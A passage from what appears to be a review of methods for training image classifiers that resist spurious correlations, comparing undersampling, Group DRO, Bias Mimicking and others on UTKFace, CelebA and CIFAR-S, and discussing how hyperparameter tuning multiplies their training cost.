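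The next table shows accuracy on bias-conflicting test images. In UTKFace, a collection of portraits, the task is to predict gender, and the spurious attribute is age or race. CIFAR-S contains ten kinds of objects, five shown mostly in colour and five mostly in grey.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Undersampling | Group DRO | Bias Mimicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, age | 47.1 | 69.8 | 75.9 | 79.1 |
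| UTKFace, race | 80.8 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 66.3 | 88.5 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-S | 82.8 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 91.1 |
| Average | 69.2 | 82.8 | 85.8 | 87.0 |

Undersampling comes within a point of Group DRO on CelebA and on UTKFace with race. On CIFAR-S, where balancing the groups leaves only a tenth of the images, it barely improves on ordinary training. Bias Mimicking is the best of the four on every dataset except CelebA, so simple sampling can compete with a method that needs careful tuning.

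Qraitem and colleagues say their method takes less time and computation to train, but they report no training times. Using fewer images per pass does not necessarily reduce computation. To give every method the same number of training steps, they trained with undersampling for 2,000 passes on CIFAR-S and 400 on UTKFace with age, compared with 200 and 20 for most other methods. The saving comes mainly from having fewer settings to tune.

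Upweighting can still require extra training runs to tune the learning rate. On CIFAR-S, it failed to train properly at the usual rate of 0.1, and Qraitem and colleagues had to search for a better one, 0.0001. Upweighting and the other sampling methods also need a group label for every training image, and it is unclear how they could help if a class appears with only one value of the spurious attribute.

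A comparison by Asaad and colleagues also supports resampling. When group labels were available, tuning the two settings of their method, GERNE, improved on ordinary group resampling by less than 0.2 points on ten-class Colored MNIST and less than 0.8 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, at every level of bias tested. The gain was large only on BFFHQ.

### Tuning multiplies the cost

A method can require more computation than a single run, because users rarely know the right settings in advance. Qraitem and colleagues searched over three settings for Group DRO on each of six tasks. The best penalty on large parameters ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 and the best group-size adjustment from 2 to 5, so the settings for one task would not necessarily have suited another. DecAug has four settings, and trying five values of each in every combination would take 625 runs. On PACS, each combination would have to be repeated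 for four choices of test domain.

Tuning takes more training runs with a second network because its settings also matter. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues considered two options for each of four reference-model settings and two learning rates for the final model. A complete search requires training 16 reference models and 32 final models, while Group DRO with the same two learning rates needs two runs.

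Creager and colleagues judged each reference model by the final classifier, so every candidate also needed a full final training run. On Waterbirds, comparing four lengths of reference training this way would take about 19 hours on the same hardware, even though the longest reference run might take only a few minutes.

LfF has only one main setting in the table, $q$, but it can change the result completely. In Creager and colleagues' Colored MNIST experiment, the default $q$ of 0.7 produced a network that used the reversed colour rule and scored 90.0% at test, while a $q$ close to 0 produced one that still largely followed colour and scored 30.6%. Choosing between them by test accuracy alone would have favoured the reversed rule.
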